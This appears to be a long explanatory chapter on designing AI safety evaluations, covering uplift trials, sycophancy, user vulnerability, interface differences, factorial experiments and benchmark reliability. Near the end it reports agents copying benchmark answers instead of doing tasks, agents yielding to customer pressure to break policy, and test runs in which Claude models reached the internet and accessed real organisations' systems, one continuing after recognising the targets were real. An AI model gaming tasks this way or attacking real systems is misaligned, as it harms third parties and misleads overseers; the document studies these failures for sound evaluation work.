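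In the trial, four of the 77 people in the group with models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the group with models and 12 per cent of the internet group would do so. Leading models had also outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, so there were good reasons to expect a large effect.

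The comparison is very imprecise because there were so few successes. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

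To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. It suggests that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in this range. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks. A larger share of them completed the step at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

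Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results differed from the benchmarks. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Participants may also have lacked the prompting skill they needed. The evidence on this is mixed, because on the one task they checked, participants who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests some practical skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

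The results do not support the claim that language models cannot help novices with dangerous biology. The trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the models it tested, or a large one from newer models, better interfaces or added tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial measured the average effect on novices, but the claim would have to hold for even the most capable of them. The tasks were also separate exercises in a laboratory the researchers had already equipped, so the results do not show whether someone could carry out a whole project.

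### Conversations that go wrong over time

The participants in both trials were trying to get correct help. Other users push a model towards a harmful or false answer, deliberately or not, and the effect can build up over many messages.

Even a test with real users can miss this if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor substitute because people often like being agreed with.

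In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many more messages it might give an answer that violated its safeguards.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6, 98.7 and 99.3 per cent of single-message requests involving clear risk. These scores don't show how the models behave in longer conversations, which Anthropic tests separately because a model's behaviour can change as the user shares more.

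Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide for people who design these evaluations, describes a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. By that standard, refusing is not always safe. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports one of the guide's examples, a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would give no support to a person in crisis.

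The guidance also recommends testing whole conversations, because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. In an example from Business Standard, the user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. His questions may look harmless individually, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic has another AI model play the user, so that each message can respond to the previous reply. If any reply is inappropriate, the whole conversation fails.

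This scoring rule suits a claim about safeguards, but it makes long conversations score worse even when the model's behaviour does not deteriorate. Suppose every reply has a 1.4 per cent chance of being inappropriate, whatever came before it. The chance that a conversation with ten replies fails is 1 − 0.986^10, or about 13 per cent. An evaluator who wants to know whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on should make the same request early in some conversations and late in others, and compare the failure rates.

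### The same advice for different people

The same reply can be safe for one person and harmful for another. Advice to pay off a debt quickly may suit someone with savings but leave someone without savings unable to pay the rent. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a safety score changes when the grader knows who is asking.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then graded each answer for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then, with the answer unchanged, for the person in a particular profile.

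Without a profile, answers scored about 5, which the scale labels "safe". For highly vulnerable people, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Scores for people with low vulnerability were 5 to 6, so the score without a profile slightly underestimated safety for some of them. For people with medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower than it did without a profile, and financial advice scored roughly the same.

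In practice, users might reveal enough about themselves for the model to adjust its advice. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profiles to the questions and collected new answers. Scores for the most vulnerable group rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a grader who had not seen the profiles. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. On average, professionals and users had 4.5 of their top five facts in common for health and 3.75 for finance.

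The weakest part of the study is the grader, whose scores nobody checked against those of human experts. Kempermann and colleagues take the similar pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the grader is reliable. But the same grader scored every answer, so if it marks down any advice to a person whose profile lists debts and illnesses, that bias would appear across all the models and subjects. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a generic score can hide differences between users than it is that the true difference is two points.

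An evaluator can account for differences between users without lengthening the questions. She can write a few profiles of likely users, have suitable experts grade the same replies for each profile, and report the scores separately. An average over all users would hide poor advice to a small vulnerable group.

### The interface the user sees

Most people use a model through a product, while most evaluators use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts and receive replies. The product and the API can differ in their hidden instructions, moderation and search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API, using GPT-5.3 Instant in both. They sent 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, another multiple-choice safety benchmark, through each interface with web search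 on and off. They ran every combination three times, collecting 4,812 responses.

| Benchmark | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons. On SafetyBench, accuracy fell by 7.9 points through the API but only 1.5 on the website, and the API scored higher than the website without search but lower with it. Testing search only through the API would therefore have greatly overestimated the loss for people using the website. On BBQ, the website scored slightly lower than the API both with and without search, but neither difference was statistically significant.

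Individual answers can change more than overall accuracy does, but some would change even between runs on the same interface. On BBQ without search, two runs of the same question gave different answers 8.9 per cent of the time when both used the API, 10.0 per cent when both used the website, and 13.0 per cent when one used each. Most of the difference between the API and the website is therefore ordinary variation between runs, though the interface adds to it.

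The sources differed much more than the answers did. With search on, only 4 per cent of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's replies and the website's. Users who rely on the website's links to check medical or legal information may therefore see very different evidence from what an API test recorded. The study did not assess whether either set was better.

Encarnación and colleagues also argue that a safeguard is useless if someone can get past it by resubmitting the question. The concern is reasonable, but their data barely test it. The model declined to answer in only six of 4,812 responses, and the questions were about bias and safety knowledge, not requests for dangerous help.

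The audit covers one company's model during one week, with multiple-choice questions and no personal accounts. It cannot show which part of the product caused the differences. Longer conversations may reveal other differences. Encarnación and colleagues cite Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who found that pushback and sycophancy differed between ChatGPT and the API over several turns. Anthropic advises evaluators to match the access method and environment to the risk they are making a claim about. For a claim about ChatGPT's users, that means testing ChatGPT, even though an API is easier to automate. To collect answers from the website, Encarnación and colleagues had to build a system of automated browser sessions with delays between requests.

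### Participants, simulated users or recorded conversations

Testing with real participants is the most direct way to find out what people do with a new model's answers, and it can cost less than evaluators might expect. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in less than eight weeks. That total excludes the doctors' time, the recruitment platform's fees and the researchers' own work. A trial of practical skills costs far more. Hong's participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a combined total of about 22,600 paid hours.

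Studies with human participants still leave out some of what happens in real use. Researchers cannot ethically leave someone with a real emergency to rely on an untested chatbot, and people who volunteer for a study may not include the most vulnerable users or determined attackers. Trials are also slow. Bean and colleagues published their results 16 months after they finished collecting data, by which time companies had released newer models.

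Simulated users can talk to every new model within hours, for the price of the computing. They are most useful for finding failures. If a simulated user persuades a model to help with a scam using messages a person could have sent, the failure is real, even if the simulator is unlike an ordinary user. If the simulator finds nothing, a more inventive person might still succeed. Estimating how often a model fails with real users requires simulated users that make the same mistakes about as often as real ones, and Bean's simulated patients did not.

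In recorded conversations, users ask vague questions and omit details, which simulators tend not to reproduce. The main difficulty is access, because companies hold most of the records and users have a right to privacy. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that people could donate their conversations, but donors may not be typical users. Records also leave out anything the user didn't type, such as her debts, and usually what she did after the conversation. Her later messages respond to the old model's replies, so evaluators can learn only a limited amount by replaying them with a new model.

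An evaluator can combine the three. For the furniture shop's agent, she could take opening messages from past customer conversations and have simulated customers continue them in hundreds of ways. She could then recruit participants for the situations where a failure would change the decision to launch, such as a customer asking the agent to use a new email address. If she also wants to estimate a failure rate from the simulated customers, she should first give them and the participants the same tasks with the same agent. The agent should fail on the same tasks and at similar rates with both groups, because the averages could match even if it failed too often with simulated customers on some tasks and too rarely on others.

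## Choosing factors by experiment

Adding realistic users to a test multiplies the number of conditions. An evaluator who adds a difficult user, a set of tools and a long conversation to a bare prompt already has eight combinations, and her full list may have ten factors. She can shorten the list with a small pilot, in which she runs some conversations in a planned set of combinations and estimates how much each factor affects the result. She then spends the main budget on the factors with the largest effects. Messing (2026) recommends this approach in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* because one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variation in the tests he analysed.

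### Why changing one factor at a time can fail

Suppose an agent can always edit customer records, and a company wants to know how often the agent makes changes that company rules forbid. The evaluator considers three factors, each either present or absent: extra tools for email and running code (T), a long session (L), and pressure from a user who keeps insisting after a refusal (P). The table gives invented rates of these unsafe actions.

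| | Short session, calm user | Long session, calm user | Short session, pressing user | Long session, pressing user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tools | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Extra tools | 2% | 3% | 20% | 23% |

If she starts from the simplest condition and changes one factor at a time, each change raises the rate from 1 to 2 per cent. If she then adds up the three increases, she will predict a rate of 4 per cent when all three factors are present, but the true rate is 23 per cent. Her prediction is too low because it treats each factor's effect as independent of the others, when the tools are far more dangerous if somebody is pushing the agent to misuse them.

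A full factorial design avoids this assumption by testing all eight combinations. She can then calculate each factor's main effect, the average change in the result when that factor changes, across all levels of the other factors. The four conditions with extra tools average 12 per cent and the four without average 2, so T has a main effect of 10 points. P also has a main effect of 10. Long sessions average 7.75 per cent and short ones 6.25, so L has a main effect of 1.5 points.

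The tools raise the rate by 1 point on average with a calm user and by 19 with a pressing one. By convention, the interaction between T and P is half the difference between these effects, or 9 points. The main effect of the tools is the average of the two, or 10 points, but with an interaction this large, it doesn't match the effect in any actual situation. The tools raise the rate by 1 point with a calm user, whatever the session, and by 18 or 20 points with a pressing user, depending on the session.

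The full design also makes better use of the budget. If she spreads 800 conversations over the four one-at-a-time conditions, only 400 of them help estimate the effect of T. In the full design, all 800 do, because every conversation either has the tools or lacks them.

### Running half of the conditions

When there are more factors, evaluators can seldom run every combination. A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of them. For the three factors here, half of the full design could consist of T alone, L alone, P alone and all three together, so that each factor is present in two conditions and absent in two.

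The rates in these four conditions are 2, 2, 2 and 23 per cent. The two conditions with a long session average 12.5 per cent and the two without average 2, so L appears to have an effect of 10.5 points. Its main effect in the full design was 1.5 points, and the other 9 come from the interaction between T and P, because in these four conditions the session is long exactly when T and P are both present or both absent. No analysis of these four results alone can separate the effect of L from that interaction.

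Statisticians call this problem confounding or aliasing. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as one drawback of such a design. Here T and P also appear to have effects of 10.5 points, close to their true main effects of 10. All three factors would look equally important to an evaluator, who would have no way to tell that one of them hardly matters.

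She can find out by running the other four conditions. The textbook page *Generators and defining relationships* explains that the two halves together make up the full design and remove the aliasing. In the second half, a long session appears to lower the rate by 7.5 points. The average of the two estimates, 10.5 and −7.5, is 1.5, which is the main effect of L. Half the difference between them is 9, which is the interaction between T and P. She should run the conditions in random order, because a provider might update the model halfway through the experiment.

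With more factors, she can choose a fraction that avoids the worst confusion. Statisticians grade these designs by resolution. A resolution III design, like the half above, mixes main effects with interactions between two factors. Resolution IV separates main effects from those interactions but mixes some of the interactions with each other, and resolution V separates them all. For ten factors, resolution IV takes 32 conditions and resolution V takes 128. Many unsafe actions need both an opportunity and some pressure to take it, which is an interaction. A resolution III design is therefore risky in safety work unless the evaluator has kept enough budget for a follow-up.

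### When a factor can stay fixed

The evaluator now wants to know which factors she can hold at one level in the main test. Global sensitivity analysis, which studies how the inputs of a system contribute to variation in its output, offers two measures. Let Y be the unsafe-action rate in a condition and X a factor:

- First-order index of X = Var(E[Y given X]) / Var(Y)
- Total-effect index of X = E[Var(Y given every factor except X)] / Var(Y)

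The first-order index is the share of the variance in the rate that factor X explains on its own. The total-effect index also includes every interaction that involves X. To calculate the total-effect index, an evaluator holds the other factors at one combination and measures the variance of the rate when only X changes. She then averages this variance over all combinations of the other factors and divides by the total variance.

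The eight rates have a variance of 71. Adding the tools changes the rate by 1, 1, 18 and 20 points in the four combinations of session and user. The variance of two equally likely values is the square of half the difference between them, so the four variances are 0.25, 0.25, 81 and 100. Their average is 45.4, so the total-effect index of T is 45.4 / 71, or 0.64. For L, the changes are 1, 1, 1 and 3 points, so the average variance is 0.75 and the index is 0.75 / 71, or about 0.01.

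| Factor | Main effect | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tools (T) | 10 points | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Long session (L) | 1.5 points | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pressing user (P) | 10 points | 0.35 | 0.64 |

By the usual rule, a factor can be fixed at any level if its total-effect index is close to zero. A low first-order index is not enough, because a factor can have large effects that cancel out on average. In Gringras's sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. For those two models, with direct prompting and map-reduce as the two levels, the scaffold has a first-order index of about 0.001 and a total-effect index of 0.44, so fixing it because of the low first-order index would have led to wrong conclusions about both models.

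A factor with a low total-effect index can still matter for some claims. The index measures the factor's share of the variation over all the tested conditions, but a claim about the worst case depends on only one of them. In the invented example, a long session raises the worst rate from 20 to 23 per cent. If the company's limit were 22 per cent under the worst conditions, fixing L at "short" would lead to the wrong decision.

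### Choosing levels

The claim determines whether a factor's levels come from ordinary use or from the worst plausible conditions. The levels should be far enough apart to reveal an effect, since comparing sessions of ten and twelve messages reveals little about sessions of a hundred. Budgets and session lengths are worth testing at a third level, because two levels cannot reveal a curve. If failures peak at a medium token budget, where the agent has enough tokens to start a risky action but not to check it, a test of only small and large budgets could miss the peak.

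Each level of a factor must also leave the task intact. Messing tested MMLU questions with several prompts. With four of them, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent, and the prompt accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70 per cent. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it did not meet the test's requirement for a fixed answer format. An evaluator who hadn't read the replies could easily have concluded that models are extremely sensitive to wording.

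A pilot with equal numbers in each condition can find the important factors. Estimating a product's rate also requires the proportions in real use. The eight invented rates average 7 per cent, but if every customer has the tools, all sessions are short and one user in 20 is pressing, the product's rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.9 per cent. The indices also change with the proportions.

### How many runs

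With 100 conversations in each of the eight conditions, every main effect and interaction has a standard error of about 1.7 points. That is precise enough to detect the 10-point effects and the 9-point interaction, but not the 1.5-point effect of a long session. Chance differences between conditions would also raise the estimated total-effect index of L from 0.01 to about 0.05, so unimportant factors tend to look slightly important in small pilots. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 20 to 23 per cent, she would need about 2,900 conversations in each of those two conditions.

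Detecting rare behaviour takes many more runs. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be 3 per cent. The furniture shop needed 3,000 clean runs to support its claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

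It is hard to screen factors by counting rare failures, because a small experiment may produce none. Suppose a factor raises the failure rate tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With 300 conversations at each level, there is about a 72 per cent chance of seeing no failures at either level. Each zero is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, so the result would not be good evidence that the factor makes no difference.

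An evaluator can make such failures easier to study by setting the other factors to their harshest plausible levels, or by counting earlier steps towards the failure, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked. Both methods help identify which factors matter, but neither measures how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. A factor that makes attempts more common may also have no effect on how many succeed.

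The runs also have to be independent. In the simulation by Bean and colleagues, ten patients with the same scenario and model nearly always either all chose correctly or all chose incorrectly. If the shop runs 30 scripts 100 times each, it has 3,000 conversations but only 30 distinct customers. The 3/n bound then applies only to those 30 scripts, not to a customer who writes something else.

### What one pilot found

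Messing shows how such estimates can guide spending on a real safety test, the AILuminate benchmark. It comes from MLCommons, an industry association that also funded his work. He took 141 items, each a prompt with a reply from one of four models, and asked three language models to judge whether the replies were safe, using several wordings of the instructions. The judge can change a safety score in the same way a deployment factor can, though it isn't one, because customers never deal with it.

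The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7 per cent came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4 per cent from judges responding differently to the wording. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. An evaluator who tested several wordings with only one judge would have missed most of the variance.

Messing used these estimates to project the precision of 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using three judges and five wordings with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the one-judge, one-wording design and reduce the error by only 5 per cent more. He reports that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a run eight times larger.

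The recommendations do not carry over to other tests. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, so adding questions helped most. Evaluators therefore need to pilot their own test instead of relying on percentages from another one.

Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using data on 17 models in six harnesses. The published error bars reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he recalculated the error bars to include differences between tasks and harnesses, they separated none of the pairs. Neighbouring models on that leaderboard could therefore change order in another harness, even if every rerun in the original harness gave nearly the same score.

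### Can a leaderboard rank models?

Messing's method is based on generalizability theory, which researchers first used to measure how much people's test scores depend on the examiner, the questions and the occasion. The theory divides the variation in scores into parts. Reliability is the share that comes from differences between the things being compared. It runs from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1, where the ranking would stay the same under new conditions of the same kind.

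Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose large gaps between scaffolds raised doubts about its model rankings. Their main dataset contains 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, made by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They count the same model at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. For one benchmark, their formula for how reliably it ranks models is:

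Reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT is the variance from models being better at different tasks, and MS is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds. E is the remaining variation between single attempts. The number of tasks is t, and the number of scaffolds is s. If a scaffold raises every model's score equally, the formula leaves out that effect because it doesn't change the ranking.

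Suppose M is 1, MT is 2, MS is 0.5 and E is 3.29. The first three values are invented, but E is 3.29 in the statistical model Hardy and colleagues use for pass-or-fail tasks.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one scaffold | 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.033) | 0.64 |
| Unlimited tasks, one scaffold | 1 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 33 tasks, three scaffolds | 1 / (1 + 0.061 + 0.167 + 0.033) | 0.79 |

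More tasks reduce MT/t and E/(t × s) but not MS/s, so with one scaffold the reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks are added. Spreading 99 attempts per model over three scaffolds raises it to 0.79.

The real benchmarks have similar ceilings. This table gives five of the nine, and its last column shows the reliability for ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold.

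| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Across all nine benchmarks, the same scores give a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. A buyer choosing between finished systems wants to know which combination of model and scaffold works best, so differences between scaffolds are part of what she is measuring. Those differences count as error for someone who wants to know which model is better in scaffolds of that general kind.

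The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor predictor of how reliably it ranks models. Of the nine benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web has the second-most tasks but the least reliable ranking, while CORE-Bench Hard has the second-fewest tasks and the most reliable ranking. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking would rise by at most 0.097, the gain for tau-bench Airline.

The individual estimates are uncertain, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the models' ranking, on a similar scale from 0 to 1. Their estimate for Online-Mind2Web is 0.151, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.577. HAL's general-purpose and specialist scaffolds may also differ from each other more than the two or three scaffolds a developer would seriously consider. Reliability would also fall if the models became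 more alike, even if the benchmark stayed the same.

When a claim covers agents' performance across many kinds of work, adding benchmarks helps more than adding tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all of HAL costs more than $47,000, but they estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

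As a check, they compared their adjusted ranking with four outside benchmarks. It agreed with all four better than a simple average of HAL scores did, but three of the comparisons included only six or seven models, and none of the differences was statistically clear on its own. This advice also doesn't help someone with a narrow claim. The furniture shop, for example, would learn little about misdirected email by adding competition programming to its test.

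A claim that a model scores above some threshold is harder to support than a ranking, because a scaffold that shifts every model's score equally can change whether the claim holds, but not the ranking. The variance between scaffolds therefore also counts as error. If that variance were 1 in the invented example, unlimited tasks on one scaffold would give a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.4, instead of 0.67. Hardy and colleagues find that HAL's benchmarks do not support reliable absolute scores.

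### How a small share can hide a large effect

Reports of variance shares need careful reading. Gringras divided the variation in his 60,112 safety results as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Interaction of model and benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Interaction of scaffold and benchmark | 1.5% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
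| Everything else | 77.6% |

Evaluators have reason to consider the scaffold despite its 0.5 per cent figure. In the same data, map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, and DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores differed by 47.5 points between the best and worst scaffolds.

The share is small partly because each result is a single answer, either safe or unsafe, and single answers vary widely because some questions are easy and others are hard. Even if one scaffold gave safe answers 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the choice between them would explain only about 1 per cent of the variance between answers. In the invented example, the total-effect index of the extra tools is 0.64 when calculated from the eight rates but only 0.07 when calculated from individual conversations, although the tools are equally dangerous in both cases. An evaluator who uses the index to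 decide which factors to fix should therefore calculate it from the rates.

The 0.5 per cent also covers only the scaffold's main effect. The two scaffold interactions in the table add 2 percentage points, and Gringras finds that the three-way interaction of model, scaffold and benchmark adds about 0.8. Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA but raised them on XSTest and OR-Bench, and such opposite changes partly cancel in a main effect.

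The comparison with the benchmark's 15.1 per cent has limited use. Scores on bias questions and sycophancy questions differ because the questions measure different things. A developer may be able to make a product safer by switching scaffolds, but not by switching from one benchmark to the other.

Gringras also calculated how reliably a single overall safety score would rank the models across scaffolds and benchmarks. His estimate is 0.251, but with only five models the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.879. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. The data are too limited to show whether the overall score is useless or quite good, which is a reason not to base a release decision on it.

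### Deciding what to test

An evaluator can use these measures to choose which factors to test, by comparing the cost of testing each one with the expected cost that the test would avoid. Let q be the chance that leaving the factor out would lead to the wrong decision, d the chance that the test would reveal this, C the cost of the wrong decision and K the cost of the test. The factor is worth testing if q × d × C is greater than K.

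q depends on the likely size of the factor's effect and the distance between the current result and the limit. Suppose the company will launch its agent if the unsafe-action rate is below 5 per cent under the worst conditions it expects, and the agent scores 2 per cent with the extra tools, a short session and a calm user. A factor has to add at least 3 points to change the decision. The evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a pressing user would add that much, and a 1 per cent chance that a long session would. A wrong launch would cost $200,000. Testing either factor would cost $5,000 and have a 90 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Testing the pressing user is therefore worth about 0.3 × 0.9 × $200,000, or $54,000, and testing the long session is worth $1,800. She should test the pressing user, fix session length at its usual level, and report that she fixed it.

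Whether a factor matters can change after each result. Once she finds a rate of 20 per cent with a pressing user, the company will not launch, and a long session that raises the rate to 23 per cent does not change that decision. If the developer then adds a safeguard that lowers the rate to 4 per cent, a rise of one point would matter, and she should reconsider the long session. She should also estimate each factor's effect in the worst combination she considers plausible, because measuring the effect of a pressing user without tools would have misled her here.

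These probabilities are guesses, but rough guesses are often enough, because $54,000 and $5,000 are far apart. The rule works less well for catastrophic errors. If a mistake could kill many people, the answer may depend on whether q is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and an evaluator rarely has the evidence to tell which. She should then test every plausible factor she can afford to and narrow the claim to exclude the rest.

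Somebody also has to think of a factor before an experiment can give it a value of q. If nobody had listed the pressing user, the pilot would have tested only tools and session length, with a calm user, and found rates of 1, 2, 2 and 3 per cent. Each factor would have had an effect of 1 point, with no interaction, and every rate would have been below the 5 per cent limit. The company would then have launched an agent that makes unsafe changes in 23 per cent of long sessions with pressing users. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete estimates.

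## Checking results against logs and real use

A factor that nobody listed may show up in the test logs or in how the system behaves after release. Checking both can also show that a listed factor was at the wrong level in the test. Evaluators should check the logs first, because comparing a test with real use is of little value if the test did not run as planned.

### Reading the transcripts

Most agent benchmarks report only whether the agent passed each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators also need to study the log. The log records what the agent received, each step it took, what it submitted and how the grader scored it. They read hundreds of published logs and compared their findings with reports from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and others.

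Some scores were too high because agents found the answer without doing the task. Agents that were supposed to research questions on the web came across the benchmark's dataset and copied the answers. On SWE-Bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, some found the fix in a later version of the code that was still in the test environment. A programmer with a new bug has no later version to copy, so these scores depended on something available only in the test.

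Other scores were too low. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17 per cent. On one cybersecurity test, researchers improved performance by 10 per cent just by installing software packages that the default scaffold lacked. The UK AI Security Institute found that some failures in its own cybersecurity tests were refusals, in which the model declined the task or quietly stopped working on it, so they are poor evidence that the model couldn't do the tasks.

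A pass-or-fail score also gives the same mark to an agent that makes a typo and one that deletes a branch of the code, so evaluators can tell them apart only by reading the log.

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, using runs by 13 models. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially ones that more capable agents failed more often. They then used two language models to review the failed runs, and checked each task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading.

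The researchers scored each agent by the share of tasks it would solve five times out of five. Removing the faulty half of the tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The removed tasks must have averaged 1.6 per cent, since (1.6 + 40.0) / 2 = 20.8.

The corrected average is probably the better estimate, but it may be somewhat too high. The search began with tasks that agents failed, and the language models were instructed to ignore any run marked as a success, so the search could find faults that lowered a score but not faults that raised one. People also disagree about what counts as a fault. An earlier check by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, of which 20 were also on Kirgis's list. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, so an evaluator who relied on either model alone would have thrown out some sound tasks.

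The logs also showed that two models with similar overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, responded differently to pressure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pushing the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in. A company that expects insistent customers would care more about this difference than about the overall scores.

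How carefully evaluators need to count depends on what they are looking for. Even one confirmed case of an agent deleting a database matters, so they can search the logs broadly and check every hit by hand. To find out whether shortcuts inflated a score, they need to compare how often shortcuts occur in passed and failed runs, because a shortcut that appears only in failed runs did not raise the score.

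### When an isolated test was not isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much larger log review, covering 141,006 runs. Anthropic began the review in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

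All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environments it was using. Neither company noticed until the review, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

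The evaluators had assumed that the models had no internet access when they did. A capability score from such a run may include help that the designers thought they had ruled out. The runs are also hard to interpret as evidence of propensity, because the models that attacked real systems had been told to attack and falsely assured that they were offline. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had disclosed the connection.

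The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model was also in a different scenario, so the effects of model and scenario can't be separated.

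Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the runs had a live connection, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often a connected model would attack a real system. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products and believes would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It has an interest in that conclusion, and was discussing an independent review with METR.

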